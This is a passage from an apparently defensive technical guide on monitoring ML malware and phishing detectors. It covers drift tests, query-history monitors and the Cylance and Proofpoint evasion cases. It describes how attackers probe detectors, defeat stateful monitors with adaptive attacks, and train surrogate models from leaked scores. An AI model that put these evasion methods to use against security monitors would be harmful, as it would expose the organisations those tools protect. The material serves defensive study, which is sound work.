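A newer model can rescan stored items and flag some that an older one passed. Repeat scans by updated antivirus engines similarly found the late-detected files in EMBER2024. Cloudflare's free Retro Scan tool runs the company's models over messages already in an organisation's Microsoft 365 inboxes to look for phishing that the current filter let through. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in finding some.

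A rescan gives only a minimum for the number of missed attacks, because the old and new models may miss the same ones, especially if the new model was trained on the old one's alerts. Rescanning also creates work, because at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, one day's events in the example would produce about 1,000 false alerts and, if detection had fallen to 50%, reveal at most 50 missed attacks. The organisation must also have kept the original items, and a phishing link may no longer work by the time of the rescan.

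Comparing the attacks caught by two tools can give an estimate of how many both missed. Suppose an email filter catches 80 attacks, a separate link checker catches 60, and 48 of these are caught by both. The filter caught 48 of the link checker's 60, or 80%. If the tools make mistakes independently, the filter's overall detection rate is also about 80%, so its 80 catches imply about 100 attacks in total. Together the tools caught 92 different attacks, so about eight got past both.

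The estimate can be badly wrong if the tools tend to catch the same attacks. Suppose there are still 100 attacks, but 57 appear on both lists. The filter now seems to catch 95%, which implies about 84 attacks in total and only one that got past both tools, when 17 actually did. Zhu and colleagues found strong correlations between antivirus engines, so this is a realistic danger, particularly when vendors share threat lists. Both tools also have to examine the same items, so the method doesn't work for the successive stages of an antivirus product, which have no overlap to count.

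### When the measurement itself is faulty

A detector can appear to fail because of a fault in the systems that supply its data or labels. Sophos built AI Total, an internal dashboard, to help staff tell these faults from faults in the model. Sopan and Berlin described it in 2021, but security companies still have to make the same distinction.

The dashboard showed detection and false-positive rates alongside the volume of incoming data and the shares of it that lacked labels or file types. Staff suspected concept drift if accuracy declined gradually, and a change in the incoming data if it fell suddenly. A sudden drop in volume suggested that the telemetry feed had broken. If many labels were missing, staff could not trust the accuracy figures.

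Comparing a Sophos model with other vendors' products was also hard because they had not all scored the same files. A product that skipped the difficult ones would look better than it was. Staff could limit the comparison to files that a chosen share of the products had scored. At 100%, the comparison was fair, but the remaining files might be too few or too unusual to represent what customers received. Lower settings gave more data but less certainty that the products had scored the same files. A red border marked any product that had scored too few files.

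In one case, the measured performance of the model for Microsoft Office files fell suddenly. The dashboard showed a surge in incoming files and a low detection rate for one type of Excel document. Many of the new files were malformed, and the model had failed to scan them. The model's performance looked normal when staff excluded Excel files from the analysis. This helped staff trace the fault to Excel files, but it did not protect customers who received them.

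In another case, a data scientist noticed that the PDF model had a low detection rate for one malware family. The files were compressed archives with PDFs inside, and the model was analysing the archive as if it were the PDF. The team fixed the software that prepared the files. The overall detection rate might not have revealed this fault, because it affected only some of the files.

Sopan and Berlin offer these cases as examples of the dashboard's usefulness. They did not measure how often staff reached the right diagnosis or whether staff did so faster than before, and they left a fuller evaluation for later.

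### Cloudflare's search for phishing that users don't report

In March 2026 Cloudflare described how it used language models to find weaknesses in its email filter before users reported them. The models read unwanted emails and tag each one by the type of approach it uses. One common type was phishing that imitates a sales offer from another business. Cloudflare used the tags to collect examples, including borderline cases that its existing systems had struggled to classify, and trained a separate model on them. That model gives each message a risk score, which the filter uses along with other evidence such as the sender's reputation.

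Cloudflare says users reported an average of 965 missed emails of this type a day in the third quarter of 2025 and 769 a day in the fourth, a fall of about 20%. It says daily reports then fell by two-thirds in the first quarter of 2026, but it published the figures four weeks before that quarter ended.

The new model may well have caused much of the fall, but Cloudflare's figures can't establish this. Criminals may have sent fewer such emails, or users may have reported a smaller share of them, and Cloudflare gives no comparison with customers who didn't have the new model. It also measured success by counting user reports, which it had criticised for missing most failures. If the remaining missed emails are more convincing than the old ones, users will report fewer of them even if just as many get through. Cloudflare gives no figure for genuine sales emails that the new model blocked, so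 some of the improvement may come from a stricter filter.

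## Telling when the data has changed

Reliable labels can take weeks to arrive, but a detector's inputs and scores are available immediately. A drift test statistically compares recent inputs or scores with those from a reference period. It needs no labels, so it can raise an alarm on the day the data changes. The alarm doesn't show that the detector has become less accurate, because only some changes in the data cause errors.

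### What can change, and how fast

Input change means that a detector receives a different mix of items, but any given item is as likely to be malicious as before. For example, if a company opens an office in Brazil, its email filter will receive more messages in Portuguese. The filter may handle them well, or it may make more mistakes because it learned from very few Portuguese messages.

When prevalence changes, attacks become more or less common, but attacks and harmless items look the same as before. The detection rate and false-positive rate don't change, but the chance that an item with a suspicious feature is an attack rises or falls. Suppose a type of link appears in half of all phishing emails and in 1% of harmless ones. If one email in 1,000 is phishing, an email with the link has about a 5% chance of being phishing. If a criminal campaign raises the proportion to one in 100, the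 chance rises to about 34%.

Concept drift changes how likely a given input is to be malicious, as when the finance department in the earlier example started using password-protected archives. The archives themselves look the same as before.

Let *x* be an item's features and *y* its true label. Input change alters *p*(*x*) but not *p*(*y*|*x*). Changed prevalence alters *p*(*y*) but not *p*(*x*|*y*). Concept drift alters *p*(*y*|*x*). These categories overlap. For example, the phishing campaign above also changed *p*(*y*|*x*), from 5% to 34% for emails with the link. Researchers also use the terms differently. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification* (2025) covers only shifts that leave *p*(*y*|*x*) unchanged, while other papers call almost any change concept drift.

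Any of these changes can be sudden, gradual or recurring. A switch to a new video-calling service can change a company's network traffic overnight. A malware family may change gradually as its developers add functions, or it may change abruptly. In *LAMDA*, the collection of Android apps, most of the ten families present in almost every year kept fairly stable features, but one, umpay, changed sharply around 2017 and 2018. Tax-themed phishing recurs each year with the tax deadline. Old malware can return too. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, report that their industry partners still encounter malware years after it first appeared.

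### Tests that compare two periods

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares one number at a time, such as the detector's score, between two periods. For each possible value, it calculates the share of items at or below that value in each period. The KS statistic is the largest gap between the two shares, so it is 0 if the scores have the same distribution in both periods and 1 if their ranges don't overlap.

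For example, suppose an email filter gave 90% of messages a score below 0.5 in the reference period, 8% a score between 0.5 and 0.8, and 2% a higher score. This month the shares are 85%, 10% and 5%. The share below 0.5 has fallen by five percentage points, and the share below 0.8 by three, from 98% to 95%. The KS statistic is therefore at least 0.05.

Whether a statistic of 0.05 raises an alarm depends on the number of messages. With *n* messages in each period, the usual test at the 5% level raises an alarm if the statistic exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/*n*). This threshold is 0.061 for 1,000 messages and 0.006 for 100,000. A small office might therefore get no alarm from a shift that would clearly raise one at a large company. At high volumes, the test also raises alarms about differences too small to matter.

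The population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring, measures the size of a change rather than its statistical significance. The team divides the scores into bins and calculates

PSI = Σ (*r* − *e*) × ln(*r*/*e*),

where *e* is a bin's share in the reference period and *r* its recent share. The table applies this to the same email filter.

| Score | Reference share | Recent share | Contribution to PSI |
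|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 90% | 85% | 0.0029 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 8% | 10% | 0.0045 |
| Above 0.8 | 2% | 5% | 0.0275 |

The PSI is about 0.035. By convention, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, so this result would not raise an alarm. Yet the high-score bin has grown to 2.5 times its former size. If the filter quarantines every message that scores above 0.8 and handles 10,000 messages a day, it now quarantines 500 a day instead of 200. If the middle bin had stayed at 8%, the high-score bin would have had to grow to more than 8.5% of messages before the PSI reached 0.1.

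PSI is even less sensitive to a fall in high scores, which is what a team might see if the filter started missing attacks. If the top bin shrank from 2% to 1% of scores and the lowest bin grew to match, the PSI would be only 0.007. A team that cares about the top bin should monitor its size directly.

The customary limits also ignore sample size. With ten bins and only 100 items in each period, PSI averages about 0.18 by chance when nothing has changed. If a bin is empty, the formula requires dividing by zero or taking the logarithm of zero. Teams usually merge bins or add a small number to each share, and the result can depend heavily on the number they choose.

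The KS test and PSI can miss a change in how features combine. Suppose that half of the messages in the reference period contained only an attachment and the other half contained only a link. In recent messages, half contain both and half contain neither. Each feature still appears in half of the messages, so a test of either feature alone finds no change.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this change because it compares whole items. It uses a function called a kernel, which gives each pair of items a similarity, often between 0 and 1. Then

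MMD² = average similarity within the reference period + average similarity within the recent period − 2 × average similarity between the periods.

In the example, let the similarity be 1 for messages with the same combination of features and 0 for all others. Two messages from the same period match half the time, and messages from different periods never match, so MMD² is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0 = 1. If nothing had changed, messages from different periods would also match half the time, and MMD² would be 0. The team can check whether a smaller value could be due to chance by shuffling the messages between the two periods many times and counting how often MMD² is at least as large.

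MMD takes much more computation than the other tests. With 10,000 items in each period, one calculation compares about 200 million pairs, and the shuffling adds more computation. The result also depends on the choice of kernel and doesn't show which feature changed. Another option is to train a model to tell recent items from older ones. If the model can do this reliably, the data has changed, and the features it relies on may show how.

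### Choosing a reference period and testing repeatedly

The reference period can be fixed, such as the first month after release, or move forward with time. A moving reference adjusts to ordinary changes, but it can hide gradual drift. Suppose the filter's top bin grows by half a percentage point each month and the lowest bin shrinks by the same amount. A comparison with the previous month gives a PSI of about 0.001 at the start and even less later, so it will never raise an alarm. A comparison with the month of release gives about 0.11 after 14 months. A team can run both comparisons, the first to detect sudden changes and the second to detect gradual drift.

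The reference data should come from live use. If it came from sandbox runs, the test would mostly detect differences between sandboxes and customers' computers. It should also cover days similar to the days being tested, because comparing Sunday with Monday will show drift every week. If an undiscovered attack was under way during the reference period, its activity will count as normal.

The choice of reference period can also affect how well monitoring works in practice. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, studied Android malware detectors that send their least certain cases to analysts. They compared thresholds based on the previous six months, on all earlier months and on a fixed period at the start. The six-month thresholds kept the analysts' workload closest to the target of 11.7% of apps, but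 the average share sent to analysts still ranged from 8.9% to 23.6% across 16 ways of measuring uncertainty.

When nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level still raises a false alarm about once in every 20 tests, so a team that tests 200 features a day should expect about ten a day. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% level by the number of tests. This reduces the chance of any false alarm to about 5% a day, which still allows about 18 a year. It also makes each test less sensitive. With 1,000 items in each period, the KS statistic would have to exceed about 0.095 instead of 0.061 to raise an alarm.

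A team could also wait to respond until the same test has raised an alarm three days in a row. This filters out many alarms caused by brief disturbances, but it is less protective than it seems if all three comparisons use the same reference period, because an unusual period will distort all three results.

### Checking how well each item fits

Comparing data from two periods can show that something has changed, but not which files an analyst should examine. Other methods measure how well each file fits the class the model assigned it. The model's own confidence score is a poor guide to this fit, because a model that chooses only between "malicious" and "harmless" may give a very high score to a file that resembles neither.

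Transcend, which Jordaney and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses a method called conformal evaluation. It works as follows:

1. The team chooses a measure of how unusual an item is for a given class, such as its distance from known examples.
2. It calculates this measure for files with known labels.
3. When the model classifies a new file as malicious, the tool finds the share of known malicious files that are at least as unusual as the new one. This share is the file's credibility.
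4. If the credibility is below the threshold for that class, the tool rejects the model's answer and sends the file to an analyst.

For example, if 20 of 1,000 known malicious files are at least as unusual as the new file, its credibility is 0.02. With a threshold of 0.05, the tool would send the file to an analyst, even if the model's confidence score was 99%.

Transcendent is a later version that needs much less computation. One form sets aside a single part of the labelled data for the comparison in step 2, and another uses several parts in turn and combines the results. *Transcending Transcend* (2020) reports that the new forms matched or exceeded the original's performance. According to Herzog and colleagues, the Transcendent experiments used the thresholds that gave the best results on accepted files while rejecting fewer than 15% of files. Choosing thresholds this way requires labelled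 data.

CADE, from 2021, measures distance in a different way. It trains a neural network to convert each item into a short list of numbers, so that items of the same class end up close together and items of different classes end up far apart. This is called contrastive learning. CADE then finds the centre of each class and measures how far a new item is from it. Some classes are more spread out than others, so CADE calculates

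(item's distance − median distance for the class) / spread of distances in the class,

using the absolute value of the result. The spread comes from the median absolute deviation, which a few extreme items barely affect. If the median distance is 2.0 and the spread is 0.4, an item at distance 3.8 has a value of 4.5. *LAMDA* uses a cut-off of 3.5, so it would count this item as drifted if it fitted no other class better.

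Both methods help most when the model's mistakes are concentrated among unusual items. Herzog and colleagues tested this on Hypercube, a collection of 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. They trained ten kinds of detector on the 2021 apps, then updated them every month with labels for 400 apps, chosen mainly because the detector was uncertain about them. They measured results over the last 30 months.

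The assumption failed for CADE. Of the 1% of apps that best fitted their class by CADE's measure, the detector misclassified 16.8%, compared with a typical error rate of about 8% for all apps. This may be because malware built to resemble ordinary apps lies close to the centre of the harmless class, where neither the detector nor the distance measure flags it.

If analysts had used the other measures of uncertainty to choose the 400 most uncertain apps to check each month, they would have found between 17% and 31% of the errors, depending on the measure. They would have found about 12% by choosing apps at random.

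Transcendent did improve the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate and equals 100% for a perfect detector. When Herzog and colleagues used it to set aside uncertain apps, the score on the remaining apps rose by six or seven points. But with nine of the 16 measures, setting apps aside lowered the score because it removed correct detections faster than errors. The best result was an F1 score of only 45%. The researchers chose Transcendent's thresholds without labels, which differs from its original design, so the test doesn't show how well the original would have done.

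### Why a drift alarm and a loss of accuracy are different

Inputs often change without harming a tool's accuracy. If a large customer adds a legal notice to every email, the wording and length of its messages will change, and a drift test may raise an alarm. But a filter that relies on senders and links will work as well as before.

Even the features that a model relies on can change greatly from month to month. *LAMDA* tracked the 100 features that contributed most to a model's predictions each month, and lists from consecutive months typically had only about 18 in common. A team that treated every change as a failure would raise an alarm nearly every month. But each list came from only 100 apps, so some of the variation was probably due to chance.

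Harmful changes can also leave the inputs looking normal. Suppose that 5% of a company's emails contain links to a file-sharing site, and that 1% of these are malicious. Criminals then start using the site, while genuine use falls by the same amount. The emails look just as they did before, but 20% of those linking to the site are now malicious. No test of the inputs alone can detect this.

More often, attacks are too rare to noticeably affect the overall data. In the earlier example, only 100 of the network's million daily events were malicious. If attackers replaced all 100 with something completely different, the KS statistic for any feature would change by at most 0.0001. With a million events in each period, the test raises an alarm only if the statistic reaches about 0.0019, 19 times as much. The detector could therefore miss every attack without any sign of drift in the overall data.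 Testing only high-scoring events would make changes among them easier to find, but missed attacks often have low scores.

In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026) examined how closely signs of drift follow changes in accuracy. They used the six largest malware families in EMBER2024, the collection of files described earlier. For each two-month period, they trained a simple model that classifies files by rules. They compared each period's rules with those from the previous period and checked whether larger differences went with a change in accuracy in the next period.

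When the models distinguished one malware family from harmless files, the results varied greatly between families. One measure of rule changes had a correlation of 0.8 with the change in accuracy for the wacatac family but −0.85 for cosmu, so the same signal accompanied opposite changes in accuracy. The average correlation for the best measure had a strength of only 0.22. With two-week periods it was 0.11, which Kalný and colleagues take as a sign that drift in these families builds up slowly.

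The link was stronger, averaging 0.42, when the models had to distinguish one malware family from another, which is a different task from a malware scanner's. Even 0.42 may be too high, because the researchers tried many measures and highlighted the best, and because each correlation came from a small number of periods. For comparison, the share of files that Transcendent rejected had an average correlation of 0.23 in one form and −0.08 in the other.

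A drift alarm is therefore better used as a reason to check accuracy than as a measure of it. The team can use the alarm to decide where analysts look first or when to retrain the detector. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the detector still works.

### How quickly detectors lose accuracy

Early studies often exaggerated how well malware detectors worked. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) noted in *TESSERACT* that researchers had published F1 scores as high as 0.99 for Android malware, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Many studies had mixed old and new apps before dividing them into training and test sets, or used an unrealistic share of malware. Pendlebury and colleagues re-examined three detectors on 129,000 apps spanning more than three years. Their rules require every training app to be older than every test app, harmless and malicious apps to come from the same periods,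 and the test set to contain a realistic share of malware.

They also introduced a measure called area under time, which summarises a detector's results over successive months. For a score *f* measured in *N* months, it is

AUT = [1/(*N* − 1)] × Σ (*f*ₖ + *f*ₖ₊₁)/2,

where the sum runs over each pair of consecutive months. A detector that scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 has an area under time of 0.7. So does one that scores 0.7 in all three months. The measure shows average performance over the test but can hide a steep decline, so it is useful to report the rate of decline as well.

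The result can also depend on which year of data the researchers use for training. Using one dataset, Chow and colleagues trained the same type of detector on different years and tested each version on the following year. The area under time ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across versions. They call this "temporal luck" and recommend reporting the average and the variation over several training years.

Some apparent ageing may come from how researchers collect the data. When Chow and colleagues trained a detector on apps from Google Play and tested it on other apps from Google Play, it had an F1 score of 0.81. On apps from other stores, the score fell to 0.26, even though the experiment did not involve the passage of time. If a dataset draws more heavily on one store in later years, a detector may therefore appear to age because of the change in stores. Putting apps in date order is also difficult.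 For apps published between 2021 and 2023, the dates on which VirusTotal first received them matched their Google Play publication dates only slightly better than random dates did.

More recent benchmarks differ widely in how much accuracy detectors lose. The results below all come from recorded data, not from detectors in use.

| Benchmark | Data | Updates after training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
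| LAMDA | Android apps, 2013–2025 | None | Missed malware rose from about 2% to 51%, then 64% |
| Hypercube | Android apps, 2021–2024 | Monthly, with 400 new labels | F1 score fell by 0.8 to 1.6 points a month |
| EMBER2024 | Six file types, 2023–2024 | None | Detection rate of about 94% on files 1 to 12 weeks newer than the training data |

*LAMDA* trained a malware detector on apps from 2013 and 2014. The detector missed about 2% of malware from those years, 51% from 2016 and 2017, and 64% on average from 2018 to 2025, although detection partly recovered between 2019 and 2022. Meanwhile, the false-positive rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3%, so analysts would have received fewer false alarms even as the detector missed more malware.

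LAMDA's figures show what happens without updates, but no vendor would leave a detector unchanged for 11 years. The Hypercube detectors did receive updates, and every one still lost accuracy. A typical decline was about one point of F1 score a month, which would add up to 30 points over the 30 months. This supports an earlier finding in the extended *TESSERACT* (2024) that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time. But Herzog and colleagues also tested some of the same methods on three older Android datasets. Accuracy fell only slightly on one, stayed almost level on another and generally rose on the third. The monthly rate of decline on one dataset is therefore a poor basis for predicting how a particular product's accuracy will change.

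EMBER2024 suggests that a malware detector's accuracy can decline slowly over a few months. Joyce and colleagues conclude that their model performed well on new versions of known malware families, though it did worse on new families. The test may have been somewhat easy, because they removed near-copies only within each week, so a test file could be almost identical to a training file from an earlier week. Real malware also reappears with small changes, so this overlap is not entirely artificial.

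These benchmarks can't show whether attackers' use of AI makes detectors lose accuracy faster. In LAMDA, F1 scores fell sharply between 2023 and 2024, as AI coding tools were spreading, but they had also fallen sharply between 2016 and 2017. The collection contains relatively little malware from 2017 and 2024, which by itself can lower an F1 score. LAMDA records each app's date, malware family and antivirus results, but not whether its author used AI. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know which attacks involved AI and compare how quickly detectors lost accuracy on those attacks and on others from the same period.

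## Signs that attackers are probing or evading a detector

In evasion, unlike ordinary drift, an attacker chooses an input because of how a particular model scores it. The attacker may change a file's contents or, if the tool is built on a language model, add text aimed at the model. Attackers often find a change that works by probing, which means submitting one version after another and using each response to decide what to alter next. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, estimate that a successful attack of this kind on an image classifier usually takes hundreds to thousands of submissions.

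Even a thousand probing submissions barely move the averages that drift tests track. On a service that scores a million files a day, they can change the KS statistic by at most 0.001, about half of what would raise an alarm. Comparing the model before and after an update doesn't reveal probing either, because probing leaves the model unchanged. The evidence is in how individual submissions relate to one another, so the operator has to keep a record of them.

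### What the records can show

The most direct sign is a series of near-identical files from the same source. To find one, the operator logs the time, account and network address of each submission, along with a fingerprint (a short code that lets software recognise similar files). Twenty slightly different versions of a program within an hour, from accounts that share a payment card, would be suspicious. But a software company that checks every build of its installer would leave a similar record, and an email filter receives thousands of near-copies whenever a shop sends a newsletter.

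Checking each account separately is not enough, because attackers can open more accounts. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) defeated such a monitor with fewer than 25 accounts in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tests whether pooling evidence helps with a related problem, detecting the misuse of language models for cyberattacks. In simulated traffic, a monitor that compared conversations detected 65.8% of the misuse, while one that judged each conversation alone detected 55% at the same false-positive rate of 1.47%. The monitor that compared conversations still missed about a third of the misuse.

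If the operator also logs scores, it can check whether they fall from one variant to the next. With a threshold of 0.80, a series such as 0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.84 and 0.79 suggests that somebody is changing the file to get it classed as harmless. Five unrelated scores would be in descending order by chance one time in 120, so 10,000 innocent groups of five similar files would produce about 83 false alarms. With eight scores, the chance drops to one in 40,320. A falling series can also come from an innocent developer, who may keep editing and resubmitting a program that triggered a false alarm until it passes. The scores can't distinguish this developer from a criminal, so an analyst has to look at what the program does.

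A cluster of files just under the threshold is another possible sign. Suppose about 200 files a day normally score between 0.75 and 0.80, and one day there are 300. Chance would typically move the count by about 14, so an increase of 100 is unlikely to be chance. The cause could be a new release of a popular program that scores 0.78, which you could check by counting distinct programs instead of copies. A new version of the model can also shift harmless files into the range. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) points out that an earlier method, which flags accounts for sending many borderline items, gives its warning late because an attacker who can produce such items is probably close to succeeding.

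The layers of a security product can also give conflicting results for the same file. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) explains that malware developers can alter a stored file's attributes without changing what the program does. Changing its behaviour while keeping its harmful effect is much harder. A file that looks harmless on disk but behaves like malware therefore deserves a closer look.

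But many harmless programs also behave suspiciously. Saul and colleagues used Gemini 3, a Google language model, to judge programs from sandbox reports, and it labelled 8.8% of the harmless ones as malicious. In one case, it did so partly because the program changed the computer's internet proxy settings, but a rule for that behaviour matched 158 of 7,006 harmless programs. At a rate of 8.8%, a company that sees 1,000 new harmless programs a day would have up to 88 false disagreements to investigate.

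Trident, which Saul and colleagues built, takes a majority vote among a static model, a set of behavioural rules and a language model. It caught 96.4% of the malware among programs from 2019 and 2020, with a false-positive rate of 0.03%. But a majority vote can hide signs of evasion, because a file that passes by two votes to one gets the same verdict as a file that passes unanimously, so the team monitoring the detector needs to log the individual votes. The layers may also agree on a wrong verdict, since some malware does nothing malicious in a sandbox.

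In one phishing case, a model that looks for visual imitations of well-known brands missed the phishing sites, but other parts of the same system caught them, and this disagreement exposed the evasion. The case summary comes from PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

Sometimes the first sign is a missed attack that investigators discover weeks later. The team can then search its records for earlier variants of the malicious file. A series of variants with falling detector scores suggests evasion, while an isolated file of an unfamiliar type may be something the model had never learned to detect. The team can also compare the file with similar malware that the detector caught. If the two behave alike but the missed file contains extra material whose only purpose is to lower its score, evasion is likely. Unused material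 is weak evidence by itself, because ordinary programs contain plenty of it.

The series of variants an attacker tested may be in another organisation's records. Saul and colleagues cite earlier research finding that malware developers often submit early versions to public services such as VirusTotal, then revise them until no engine raises an alarm. VirusTotal might have the whole series, while the company whose product missed the final version has only that one.

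### How a query-history monitor works

Researchers have built monitors that look for probing automatically. They call each item submitted for a verdict a query, and the monitor examines a query before the detector does. *MalProtect*, by Rashid and Such (2023), is a monitor for malware classifiers. It works as follows:

1. Software turns the submitted file into a list of ones and zeros, which record whether the file has each of at least 10,000 features, such as a call to a particular system function. This list serves as the fingerprint.
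2. The monitor adds the list to a history of the latest 10,000 queries from all users together.
3. It finds the earlier query that differs from the new one in the fewest features, and calculates how unusual so close a match is.
4. It calculates several other scores, including how many features the file shares with an earlier query and how well the file fits the pattern of the training data.
5. A small model, which the researchers trained on simulated attacks, combines the scores and decides whether an attack is in progress.
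6. If so, the monitor returns the verdict "malware" without consulting the detector. Otherwise the detector scores the file as usual.

The score in step 3 is

(average distance between training files − distance to the nearest earlier query) / average distance between training files,

where distance means the number of features that differ. If training files differ by 60 features on average and the new file differs from an earlier query by only three, the score is 0.95. If the nearest query differs by 57 features, it is 0.05. The count of shared features in step 4 covers a gap in this measure. Malware needs certain features to do its work, and these remain in every variant even when the variants differ greatly in other ways.

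Other monitors use the average distance to several earlier queries, such as the nearest 50, so one coincidental match is less likely to cause a false alarm. On a service that receives a million files a day, a history of 10,000 queries covers about 14 minutes, so the operator would need a far longer history to connect variants submitted on different days. Thirty days of fingerprints at one kilobyte each would take up about 30 gigabytes, which is easy to store, but comparing every new file with 30 million others takes some engineering.

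### Tests of these monitors

Rashid and Such tested MalProtect on two collections of Android apps and one of Windows programs. They report that it reduced the evasion rate by more than 80% and did better than three earlier monitors, and that even an attacker who knew exactly how it worked had little success.

The test was easier than real use in some respects. Rashid and Such altered lists of features without building working programs from them. They also filled the history with randomly chosen training files, which probably include fewer near-copies than real customers send, such as successive updates of the same program. The monitor might therefore raise more false alarms in real use.

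Feng and colleagues tested four other monitors, three for images and one for malware on industrial devices. These had stopped most standard attacks, but when attackers adapted to the monitor's responses, at least one type of attack on each monitor succeeded 99% of the time or more. The monitors are vulnerable because each refusal gives the attacker some information about which queries the monitor treats as too similar. MalProtect does not visibly refuse queries, which may help, but it was not among the four tested.

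When Feng and colleagues tightened one of the image monitors, its false-positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, but all the adaptive attacks still succeeded more than 63% of the time. On a service with a million harmless queries a day, that increase would mean 9,000 wrongly refused instead of 2,000. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) analyses the trade-off between detection and false positives mathematically and derives upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of monitors.

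The malware result is less certain than the image results. The monitor for industrial devices treats a program as a grid of numbers, much like an image, and Feng and colleagues altered the grids as they would alter images. But a program may not run after a few of its bytes are changed, so the altered grids may not represent working malware.

Later monitors examine the whole series of queries, which is harder to disguise than a single close match. Li and colleagues' monitor links each query to the most similar earlier ones. Queries from a probing attack form a branching tree, which ordinary queries do not. The tree forms because the attacker tries many small changes, picks a direction and repeats. The monitor had a false-positive rate of 0.04%, and adaptive attacks succeeded against it 4.08% of the time, compared with 77.63% and 87.72% against two of the monitors that Feng and colleagues had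 defeated.

Lee and colleagues look for groups of similar queries and then check how the detector's scores for them change over time. Innocent queries can also be similar, such as successive frames from a security camera, but their scores should vary independently. In an attack, each query depends on the results of earlier ones, so the scores are related. The method detected up to 100% of attack sequences with a false-positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 97% and 42% for an existing monitor. Even 6% may be too high for a security team, because a monitor that received 10,000 innocent groups of similar files each day could raise 600 false alarms.

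Both teams tested their monitors on images. Their results make it plausible that tracking the order of submissions and scores would also help protect malware classifiers and email filters, but do not show how much it would help. Neither team reported results from a security product in use, where nobody knows in advance which customers are attackers.

### Probing that the vendor never sees

A query history contains only what people submit to the operator. An attacker who tests on a private copy of the product, or on a similar model, can do all the probing there without leaving a trace with the vendor. The first submission the vendor receives may be the finished attack, with no similar earlier query in the history. *PromptRiskDB* includes another case from MITRE ATLAS in which researchers developed malicious files using a stand-in model, and most of the files then got past the real one.

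Query histories can miss attacks prepared on other models, so *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed combining them with separate defences against such attacks. A query history with no suspicious patterns is therefore weak evidence that nobody is evading the detector. Disagreement between layers of defence and later discoveries of missed attacks remain useful signs, because they depend on the finished attack and not on how the attacker prepared it.

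### The Cylance case

In July 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber announced a way to get malware past Cylance's antivirus product, which relied on a neural network. They had analysed the product's engine and model and found a strong bias in favour of files that resembled a particular video game. By their account, quoted in the AI Incident Database, exploiting this bias worked for all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and for close to 90% of a larger set of 384.

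BlackBerry Cylance (2019) first confirmed that the problem could defeat its product's anti-malware component and promised an automatic fix. On 21 July it disputed the term "universal bypass", saying that the technique worked on one component in certain circumstances. The company added checks for manipulated features, changed the model to detect when some features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

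The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an independent warning, cites a reported success rate of about 85% for the bypass and a rate of 50% in Cylance's internal tests. The difference hardly affected the risk, because even at 50% an attacker could easily find a file that worked. The Center expected the fix to stop the published technique but thought the remaining features would almost certainly allow others. It advised customers to add other layers of protection.

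That September, BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported that SE Labs, an independent testing organisation, had tried the original technique and some additional ones on the updated product, which stopped every variation. Cylance had requested the test, and its announcement does not give the number of files. The result is good evidence that the fix worked against these techniques, but it doesn't settle the CERT Coordination Center's doubt about techniques nobody had tried yet.

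A query history would probably not have revealed the research, since Skylight could study the product directly. If criminals had used the technique on customers, monitoring might have found unrelated malware families that all contained the same unexpected game material, and files with very favourable static scores that behaved maliciously once they ran. Harmless game files would also contain the material but would not behave maliciously, so checking for both signs would have reduced false alarms.

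### The Proofpoint case

Proofpoint's email filter wrote its scores into the headers of the messages it processed, where recipients could read them. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* describes how researchers at Silent Break Security collected these scores and used them to train a copy of the model. By studying the copy, they learned how to write malicious emails that the real filter scored favourably. They presented the work at the DerbyCon security conference in 2019, according to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities. The vulnerability record, Vulners' *CVE-2019-20634*, covers versions of the product up to 8 September 2019.

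*PromptRiskDB* classes both this case and the Cylance case as exercises, meaning that researchers demonstrated the weakness. Neither case shows that criminals used it.

Monitoring would have found few signs of the attack while the researchers were collecting scores. They needed varied emails to train a useful copy, and varied emails look more like ordinary correspondence than near-duplicates do. They then studied the copy offline, where monitoring could not detect it. Monitoring would have had a better chance of catching the finished emails, because a separate check of the links or the sender might have flagged emails that the model had scored favourably, and recipients might have reported some of them.

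The exposed scores were easier to address than the probing. MITRE ATLAS recommends that operators limit repeated queries and reveal fewer or less precise results. Operators can do this and still log exact scores internally, which analysts need to spot a series of falling scores. Hiding the scores slows probing, but several of the attacks that defeated the monitors in Feng and colleagues' tests used only the final verdict.

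## Signs that training data or feedback has been poisoned

Unlike evasion, poisoning changes what the model learns, so the evidence is in the training data, labels and feedback rather than in the items attackers submit to get past the detector. Detectors need regular updates, and anyone who can influence the new samples or labels can influence the next version of the model. According to Saul and colleagues, the usual response to drift in malware detection is to have experts label new samples periodically, add them to the training set and retrain the model.

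### Where bad data can get in

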